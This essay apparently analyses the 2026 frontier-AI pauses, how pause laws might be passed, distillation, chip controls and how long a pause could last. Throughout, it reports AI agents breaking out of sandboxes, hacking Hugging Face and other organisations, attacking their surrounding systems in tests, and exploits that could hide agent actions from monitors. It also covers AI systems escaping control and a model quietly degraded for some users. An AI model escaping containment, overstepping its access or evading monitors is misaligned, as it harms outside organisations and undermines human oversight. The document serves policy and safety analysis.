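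The companies might also break antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions from American antitrust law give only partial protection, so even a voluntary limit may require help from Congress or the government.

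Amodei's outline for a law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and the power to set the pace of frontier development. He would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who writes as TheZvi, strongly agrees with both points. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says Amodei simply asserts that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, a regulator could enforce all five parts well and still allow far too much danger.

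Such a law would be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says the midterms gave Democrats 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. If every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, which he considers possible. But Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats.

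Wiblin expects that winning so many votes might require weakening the bill until it was of little use. He suggests starting with measures that both parties already support. For example, Congress could require companies to protect their models from Chinese theft before they train more powerful ones. That would be a narrow version of Amodei's rule. Security experts could check compliance by trying to steal a model, so no one would have to estimate the chance of an AI takeover.

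## What the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

While politicians argued about such laws, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work. These were small trials of a pause, and most of each company kept operating.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
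| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude models hacked outside organisations during tests | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, winter | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI's summer halt

Hugging Face detected an intrusion in mid-July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected them to stay inside a sandbox, a sealed-off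 environment for risky tests. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which doesn't name them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company responded on 20 July by shutting down a software service it used for training, which it then brought back with much tighter restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold.

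A second trigger came on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that the unreleased Astra might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. From then on, researchers could run Astra only in more secure environments.

OpenAI announced the halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was the first time the company had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* said the halt was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

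OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research computers, expand its monitoring and apply its alignment methods to more stages of training. It moved safety experiments to the new environments first, which suggests that the restrictions had interrupted some safety work too. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, 39 days after the shutdown of 20 July, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

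### Where the computing power went

According to figures OpenAI published, the chips it assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after it restricted Astra. The chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of those chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had found other uses for the chips. In July, by contrast, the restrictions applied to all the models that used the service, and total computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply. A limit on one model seems to slow a company far less than a limit on a whole activity.

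Chip use doesn't directly measure research progress, because researchers may learn less from a week of experiments on a weaker model than from a week on Astra. But many findings about training methods probably carry over from one model to the next, so the restrictions may have slowed OpenAI's research only a little.

They may also have stopped some of its safety work. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra-class experiments went to runs intended to test the new safety and security measures, so some of the chips that moved to other models may have come from safety testing.

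### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's new safeguards failed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error, got limited internet access and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. So the pause must have begun on 20 September, just over three weeks after the largest run restarted.

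This halt was shorter than the summer one but broader because it also covered internal use. Work on products continued. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) updated Astra's safety documentation with a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard. OpenAI fixed them and now trains its frontier models without internet access, which it will restore once it trusts its safeguards enough.

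OpenAI's standard for restarting its largest run in August was clearly too low. It could have looked for these weaknesses then, but it found many of them only after another escape. Its monitoring did better in the tests. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said the tests found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from the monitors.

Outsiders could check little of this. METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier that year and found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

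### The shelved model

On 28 September, during the wider halt, OpenAI also stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported encouraging results for the original Astra. It had given models hacking tasks so hard that they might attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. The trouble with GPT-6.1 suggests that good behaviour in one model may not carry over to the next, even a closely related one.

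OpenAI's researchers may still have used the shelved model to build later ones, since the company resumed internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

### Anthropic's summer pause

After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test.

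Anthropic then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause covered its higher-risk training environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks. The company disclosed the pause only around the end of August.

During this pause, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had pretraining researchers work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old work.

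Such criteria are better than a fixed date because they tie the end of a pause to results. They work best for security, where a team can count the systems it has repaired. A team would find it much harder to know when it had shown that a model shares its developers' aims. Anthropic also judged its own results, since METR's embedded evaluators didn't begin work until October.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

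Amodei says no incident or suspected incident led to Anthropic's second pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints his statement that the company had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It therefore moved pretraining from November to January. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then, according to The Straits Times.

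Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. But smaller-scale research continued, and Eadicicco notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its top Mythos and Fable lines.

The extra time went to security repairs, alignment and monitoring. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur. If a shortage of human judgement limits safety research, these transfers could matter more than the delay itself. They also take staff off capability work, at least for a while.

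One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

An outsider could check when Anthropic starts pretraining, but to measure the delay they would also need to know when it would otherwise have started, and only Anthropic knew its plans. METR's embedded staff could examine old schedules and interview the people who wrote them. If companies had to register large training runs in advance, later claims of delay would be much easier to check.

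### Why six weeks may cost only days

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

The loss is small because Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods while the training run is paused, and they can use those methods when it starts. The new model arrives six weeks late, but it is better than the one they would have trained in November. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research.

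The cost of that loss depends on how much the new model speeds research up. In a simple calculation,

time lost = length of the delay × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

If research goes 5% faster with the new model, a six-week delay sets the company back two days. The same formula applies to a rule that keeps a finished model out of research for 14 days. The speeds in this table are invented.

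| Increase in research speed from each new model | Time lost to one six-week delay | Time lost to one 14-day wait | Time lost to six 14-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days | 0.7 days | 4 days |
| 25% | 8.4 days | 2.8 days | 17 days |
| 50% | 14 days | 4.7 days | 28 days |
| 100% | 21 days | 7 days | 42 days |

The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but in this calculation a loss of 2 to 3 days implies that the new AI model speeds up research by about 5–8%. That seems low if AI models keep improving quickly. If the new model made research 25% faster, the delay would set research back by more than a week.

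The calculation also assumes that the danger comes from some later model. If the next model were dangerous, delaying it by six weeks would postpone that danger by almost six weeks. Nobody knows which model will be the first dangerous one, so the median of 2 to 3 days may understate the delay's value.

### The 14-day rule

Anthropic also waits 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and the company may lengthen the wait. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

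The AI Futures Project expects this rule to matter more than the training delay if Anthropic keeps it while AI takes over AI research. In that case, it estimates a median delay of about two weeks for an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and about four weeks for one that can do nearly all white-collar work. The rule applies again with every frontier model, and each wait slows research more as the models become better researchers.

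These figures could be too high for the world as a whole, because another company might reach the milestones first if only Anthropic waits. As worded, the rule takes effect only when training ends, so it doesn't clearly stop researchers from using a partly trained version before then. Lifland still sees value in the rule as practice for stricter ones. It would be more useful practice if outsiders could see how Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier.

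Häggström finds the rule hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 extra days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. He thinks the actual number of generations may be far lower than six.

His 84 days are an upper limit, because Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model during each wait. In the table, six waits delay research by the full 84 days only if the old models are useless for it. If each model makes research 50% faster than the one before, the delay is about four weeks, the same as the AI Futures Project's estimate for the second milestone. The more careful calculation therefore strengthens Häggström's complaint.

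### Whether six weeks is a lot

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is talking about competition, so his claim is compatible with the estimate of 2 to 3 days. If Anthropic releases its next model six weeks late and its closest rival is three months behind, Anthropic loses half of its lead in the market, even though its research may have lost only a few days.

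Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, though other news could have moved the price.

Neither company's pause led its main rival to stop releasing models. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, days after Anthropic disclosed its summer pause and six days after OpenAI had restarted its own largest run. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month as OpenAI's wider halt. These releases had been in preparation for some time, so they don't show that either company took advantage of the other's pause. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.

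Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world must take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with a rough calculation. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only a 60% chance when another company in the race does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The conclusion follows from those numbers, but a company has an obvious interest in believing that it is 20 points safer than its rivals. The argument is also much weaker against a longer waiting period than against stopping entirely, because going from 14 days to 30 would hardly cause Anthropic to lose the race.

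### A longer, compulsory pause

These pauses are weak evidence about how companies would behave under a law requiring a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop and when to start again, so they had little reason to cheat. A company forced to stop for a year could lose an enormous amount of money, so it would have a strong reason to hide or rename research. It might also secretly move its chips to other models, as OpenAI did openly.

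The 2026 pauses also depended on companies finding and reporting their own incidents. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU. A compulsory pause with a similar trigger would need inspectors who could find such incidents themselves.

An industry-wide pause could be easier in one respect, because no company would fall behind its rivals by pausing. Jakub Pachocki told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for pacing across companies and countries, according to Fortune. The 2026 pauses didn't test any such tools, or whether Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did.

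Most importantly, nobody learned how much alignment research AI could do in a long pause. OpenAI spent its halts mostly on containment and monitoring, which it urgently needed, and a few weeks is too short to show whether AI systems can do several years' worth of safety research in one year. Anthropic's delay could provide a little evidence in January, if the company publishes the standard it set for its next model and the results that led it to begin training.

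## Keeping capability advances from rivals

The halts of 2026 lasted only weeks, but a year-long pause would give rivals far more time to catch up. A rival that obtained a stronger model or a better training method could continue development while everyone else paused. It might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that no other company or country could stop it. Governments that feared this would probably order their own companies to resume.

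A pause can also create new things to steal, because the people managing it may want to develop more capable AI systems for research and more efficient methods for safety work. Suppose that with six months of the pause left, a rival steals a model that makes research three times as fast. If the rival has enough chips, it can do 18 months' worth of capability research while the leader does none.

Capabilities can leak in five main ways, and some help a rival much more than others.

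| Route | What the recipient gets | Computing power it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | The whole model, but not the knowledge of how to build the next one | Enough to run the model |
| Leaked methods | A cheaper way to train its own models | Enough for a full training run |
| Distillation through public access | Part of the model's skill, mostly in the areas it asks about | Enough to train a model, but less than learning the same skills by trial and error |
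| Open publication | Methods, and sometimes weights | The same as for leaked methods or stolen weights |
| An AI copying itself out | The whole model, possibly under nobody's control | Enough to run the model |

### Stolen weights and escaped copies

A thief who has a model's weights can skip the cost of training it, remove its safeguards and train it further. Running a few copies takes a small fraction of the chips used for training. Greatly speeding up a national research programme would take thousands of copies and many more chips, so a country short of chips would gain less from the theft.

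The AI Futures Project judges that security at American companies is far from good enough to withstand a determined government. If so, China may be able to steal the models that a company races to build. The group thinks that slowing down while rushing to improve security could even leave the United States with a larger lead by the time AI becomes superhuman.

For example, suppose companies need a year to secure their weights. If they keep building better models during that year, a thief can steal a year of further progress. If they pause, the thief can get nothing better than today's best model, and can't steal the ones built afterwards. The argument fails if the companies don't spend the year securing their weights, or if thieves improve as fast as the defences do. There is also much less public evidence about theft than about distillation, since a company may not notice a theft or may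 prefer not to admit it.

The most direct defence is to isolate the computers that hold the weights. OpenAI already trains its frontier models without internet access. During a pause, a company could keep its strongest model in a single cluster that few people may enter, and limit how fast data can leave it. This would also slow safety research, because researchers would lose their online tools and outside evaluators would have to work on site.

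Isolation works best for a model that the company doesn't sell. Serving customers means putting the weights on connected servers, often in several data centres, and each is another place to steal them from. Isolation also does little against employees with authorised access. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights makes theft by one employee harder, but a government might recruit both.

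An AI system working inside the cluster is also a kind of insider. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July and again in September. That doesn't mean they copied themselves, because an agent can send commands to outside machines while its weights stay on its developer's servers, where people can still switch it off. A copy running on rented or hijacked chips would be much harder to stop. It could also end a pause without anyone stealing the weights, for instance by offering its services to a rival government in exchange for computing power.

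Limits on outgoing data help against both human and AI insiders. But thousands of copies of a model could search for a gap in those limits simultaneously, and some of them might be maintaining the security software. It makes sense to keep a model away from the systems that confine it, even if it is the best programmer available.

### Methods that people carry with them

Algorithmic secrets are harder to contain than weights because a researcher can remember an important idea and explain it in an hour. ChinaTalk lists spies, blog posts and San Francisco house parties among the ways ideas reach Chinese companies.

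A rival that learns a method still needs computing power to train a model with it. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If secret methods also let the American labs get four times as much out of each chip, their effective advantage would be 64 to 1, and a leak of all those methods would reduce it to 16 to 1. A stolen model closes the gap faster but goes out of date, whereas a good method can improve every model the rival trains afterward.

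A company can restrict each method to the people who need it. This can make safety work harder during a pause, because safety researchers often need to see how the whole system fits together. A company that divides its research this way could overlook problems with its own models, just as the few METR staff with full access overlooked points while working on the Frontier Risk Report.

Staff rules could also require researchers to wait before joining a competitor. The leading American companies are mostly in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to compete, so employers might have to keep paying former researchers while they wait. That would be expensive, but much cheaper than losing a method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to find.

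Excluding researchers because of their nationality would probably backfire. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most of the world's leading AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and a growing share stay to work there. Driving out those who came to America would deprive the safety effort of some of its best people and send their knowledge to the companies the exclusion was meant to hold back.

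### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the responses, which doesn't require breaking into anyone's systems. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, notes that many companies do this legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about rivals who do it secretly and on a huge scale.

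The technique lets a follower skip much of the expensive trial and error of reinforcement learning. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now spend more than half of their computing power on methods of this kind, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The article describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. A weak model can therefore improve quickly, but matching a frontier model takes far more data.

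Chinese companies seem to be collecting model outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* quotes Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

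These counts come from Anthropic, which is lobbying for a law against the practice. But MiniMax's behaviour would be odd for an ordinary customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

It is less clear how much the copying helps. IFP estimates that America's advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases about 6.5 months of it. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* counters that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese labs have published innovations of their own. They can both be right, since IFP's estimate leaves about half of the lead in place and doesn't imply that Chinese researchers contribute nothing.

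### How well the defences work

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims, based on early evidence, that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

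According to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, and its safeguards wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate use. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic about 5–7% of its revenue.

A cut of 90 to 99% may slow copying by much less than it seems to. According to Reuters, Anthropic measured the number of reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text in which a model works through a problem. Distillers can still see the model's answers and, when it works as a coding agent, much of what it does. ChinaTalk points out that they can test copied code and then use reinforcement learning to improve on it.

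The remaining messages could also be useful. One per cent of 180 million messages is 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples that greatly improved DeepSeek's small model. A message isn't the same as a training example, and a frontier model needs more examples than a small one, but a large percentage cut in messages still doesn't guarantee a large loss of capability. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers already offer Chinese customers access to Claude through other countries, and some sell the conversations as training data.

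Rivals can also use a public model as a research assistant. By June 2026, Anthropic had announced that its Fable 5 model would quietly become less effective for people using it to develop competing models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The secrecy makes the limit harder to evade, but it could mislead safety researchers, whose experiments often look like model development. A researcher who got poor results wouldn't know whether the idea was bad or the limit had made the model less effective. During a pause, approved safety teams should have a version without hidden limits.

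### Holding back new releases

The surest way to prevent distillation of a new model is not to release it. MiniMax's switch within a day shows how quickly a release can help a rival. ChinaTalk argues that if distillation and similar methods give China about six months of progress, and American companies delay their releases by an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the best public models might then hardly change.

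When a company holds back releases, it loses sales and the public has less time to prepare for coming capabilities. Holding back releases also conflicts with the purpose of a waiting period, which is to let the public get to know a model before it helps with AI research. But releasing the model during that period would let distillers train their own models on its outputs while the developer was still waiting to use it for research.

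As a compromise, the company could release the model first to customers whose identity it has checked, and limit how much each can use it. This would leave fewer accounts to watch. It would also exclude many honest users, and a customer who passed the check could still resell access.

### Chips

A rival that obtains an advance by any route still needs chips, so chip export controls can weaken every route. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper adds that distillation also requires a minimum amount of computing power.

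But the controls have gaps too. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which was possible because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the bill had not passed the Senate by the time Anthropic published its paper in May.

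The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases as a result, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. This suggests the controls can be effective when governments enforce them.

Even so, the controls are better at raising costs than at preventing a particular project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. It also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. If both figures are right, they bought about a sixth as much computing power that year. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* explains that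 controls affect an entire industry more than a single training run. A government that badly wanted to overtake a paused rival could pool chips from many companies to train one model.

Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while seeking coordination with China on safety. Anthropic argues that a large US lead makes productive talks more likely. That is plausible if China decides it cannot win a race. But Chinese leaders could also conclude that a pause would keep them behind, and refuse to sign anything until the controls ended. American negotiators may eventually have to give up some of the US lead to get an agreement.

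### Why estimates of the American lead differ

A domestic pause can last only as long as the lead allows, but the published estimates of that lead measure different things.

| Estimate | Source | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI | How far Chinese models have trailed American ones, by date of public release |
| 3 to 6 months | Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware | How far open-weight models trail the frontier |
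| 4 to 8 months | AI Futures Project | The current lead in raw capabilities |
| 6 to 12 months | Amodei | The most by which American companies usually lead Chinese models |
| About 12 months | AI Futures Project | How long China would need to catch up if American companies stopped |
| 13 to 14 months | ChinaTalk | How far behind China would be if it couldn't follow American advances |
| 12 to 24 months | Anthropic | The lead America might secure by closing loopholes in its controls |

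Some estimates of the gap between leader and follower look backward and others look forward. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, defines the backward-looking gap as how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and the forward-looking gap as how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. Epoch measures the backward-looking gap, which is easier because both models already exist. The managers of a pause need to know the forward-looking gap, and estimating it requires guesses about future chips, talent and copying.

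Release dates are another problem. ChinaTalk argues that Epoch's method understates the American lead by about two months, because American companies often keep their best models internal while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a poor proxy for Chinese models, because some come from other countries and Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private.

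The AI Futures Project's two estimates are the most useful for planning. If China advanced at the usual American speed, it would close a gap of four to eight months in the same amount of time. Taking a year would mean moving at a third to two-thirds of that speed. The group made both estimates by judgement, so they make the assumed slowdown clear but can't show that it would happen.

A new crackdown could quickly widen the gap. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that tighter rules on chips and distillation could widen it to nine months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

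### What slowing down does to the lead

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar routes.

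Two extreme cases show why the division matters. Suppose American companies begin six months ahead, slow down or stop for a year, and then return to full speed for another year. An independent rival always advances at the normal American pace. A pure copier reaches each American level of capability exactly six months later. The table shows the American lead in months of progress at the normal pace, and a negative number means the rival is ahead.

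| Type of rival | American companies' first year | Lead after the first year | Lead after a second year at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Half speed | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Stopped | −6 | −6 |
| Copier | Half speed | 3 | 6 |
| Copier | Stopped | 0 | 6 |

For every month of progress that American companies give up, they permanently lose a month of their lead over a rival that develops AI independently. Their lead over a rival that copies them also shrinks during a slowdown, but it recovers afterwards. Slowing down early therefore does little to reduce that lead later, when AI is more dangerous. If American companies stop completely, the copying rival can catch up, but it then has nothing left to copy.

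Real rivals both copy the leader and do their own research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a company with few chips to keep up: finding better methods itself, replicating the leader's innovations, and training on the leader's models. Only the first lets it overtake the leader, but catching up by copying makes overtaking easier later. This is the main weakness of the reassuring argument that copying only lets rivals catch up. Nobody can make a rival stop once it draws level during a pause, and it will then have models as good as the leader's to help with its own research.

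Instead of stopping, American companies could reduce that danger by continuing at about the speed China would manage without their help. If their security is poor, racing ahead gains them little because China follows close behind. A strict halt would make more sense once they had improved their security or China had agreed to stop too.

Chinese companies may also become less dependent on American models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling outside models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Information attributed the ban to fear of the White House, but a Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could close the gap but would hardly ever produce a better model. Blocking distillation could push other Chinese companies to develop their models independently too. They would fall further behind at first, but a later American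 pause would slow them down less.

That isn't a good reason to allow the copying, because Chinese companies already have strong motives to become independent and a larger lead is useful immediately. But it does mean a government shouldn't assume its lead will recover as easily in 2028 as it might have in 2026.

Better security and tighter controls may not lead to a pause if politicians always want a bigger lead first. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough. She thinks fear of losing to China leads people to overreact to selective evidence of Chinese progress. Setting a figure in advance would help. For example, the government could commit to slowing down when independent estimates put the forward-looking gap above nine months, and to speeding up again if it fell below three.

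### Secrecy and published safety research

Secrecy protects a company's lead, but it also hides mistakes in its safety research. Outsiders can't test a monitoring method they have never seen, and the company's staff may share the assumptions that led to the mistakes.

Secrecy could also make rivals more dangerous. Distillation lets a company copy a model's skills without building safeguards to match. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. It also cites a government evaluation in which testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic has an interest in making its competitors look careless, but such a wide gap on the same test is hard to dismiss. If the leader's capabilities will leak anyway, it is better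 for its safety methods to spread too.

How much a publication helps rivals depends on what it reveals. A report that a test missed a certain kind of deception should help everyone improve their tests and do little to make models more capable. A training method that makes a model more honest may also make it better at programming. Code that reveals the design of a frontier model could help a rival even if it was written purely for a safety experiment.

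A company could delay publishing a risky method, since a rival doesn't need the method until it can build a model to which the method applies. If the rival is six months behind and would take two months to adopt the method, the company could wait up to four months and still leave the rival enough time. But the real lead could be shorter, and with Epoch's smallest gap of four months, the company could wait only two.

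The leader can't wait that long for criticism of its own work. If its managers plan to rely on a new monitoring method to run a stronger model, someone needs to find the method's flaws first. Embedded evaluators could check it confidentially, and so could safety teams at other American companies if antitrust law allowed. But a handful of confidential reviewers will miss things that a wider group would notice. The managers should therefore be most willing to publish the results that justify moving to a stronger model, even if doing so shortens their lead by a few weeks, because a mistake in those results could cause the catastrophe the pause is meant to prevent.

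## How long a pause can last and how it ends

Better security can lengthen a lead over rivals, but it can't turn a few months into ten years. A ten-year pause would require the rivals to stop as well, so how long a pause can last depends mainly on who takes part.

### What different lengths allow

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, sorts the possibilities by how much political will there is. The lengths in this table come from an AI-generated abstract of Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). The last column applies Kwa's guess that Agent-2 would do safety research at ten times human pace.

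| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Research by Agent-2, in years of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 100 |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 10 to 30 |
| C | A leading company, using its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 1.7 to 7.5 |

Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power, and under Plan E hardly anyone works on safety. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

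In two months, a company can repair its monitoring and close security holes, which is roughly what OpenAI did in its 2026 halts. In nine months, it could also train one new model with a safer method, test it and perhaps try once more. It would then have to hand safety research over to AIs quickly, with many problems unsolved.

A pause of one to three years would allow several rounds of research, testing and moving to a stronger model, and the managers could finish an experiment that takes two years. A ten-year pause would let them abandon a failed approach and start another, and students who entered the field at the beginning would be experienced researchers by the end.

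Greenblatt has a good record as a forecaster. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that he ranked second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest on AI. But nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers. The gap between 7% and 75% also reflects more than the value of time, because a world that agreed on Plan A would probably spend more on safety and take fewer chances too. After weighing how likely and how dangerous each plan is, Greenblatt still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D.

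An agreement between the United States and China would not by itself secure a ten-year pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect the next closest country to catch up within a couple of years unless the two powers enforce the agreement worldwide.

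### The deal in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a slowdown about as long as the one in Greenblatt's own Plan A. It is a recommendation written as a story, in which the American government makes wise choices throughout, while other countries act in their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The AI Futures Project says that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this world without the deal, which delays it until 2040.

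Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how two countries that don't trust each other could check on each other's chips:

1. Both countries send inspectors to the few companies that design and make AI chips, which may supply only licensed customers.
2. They trace the existing chips through sales records and other evidence. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
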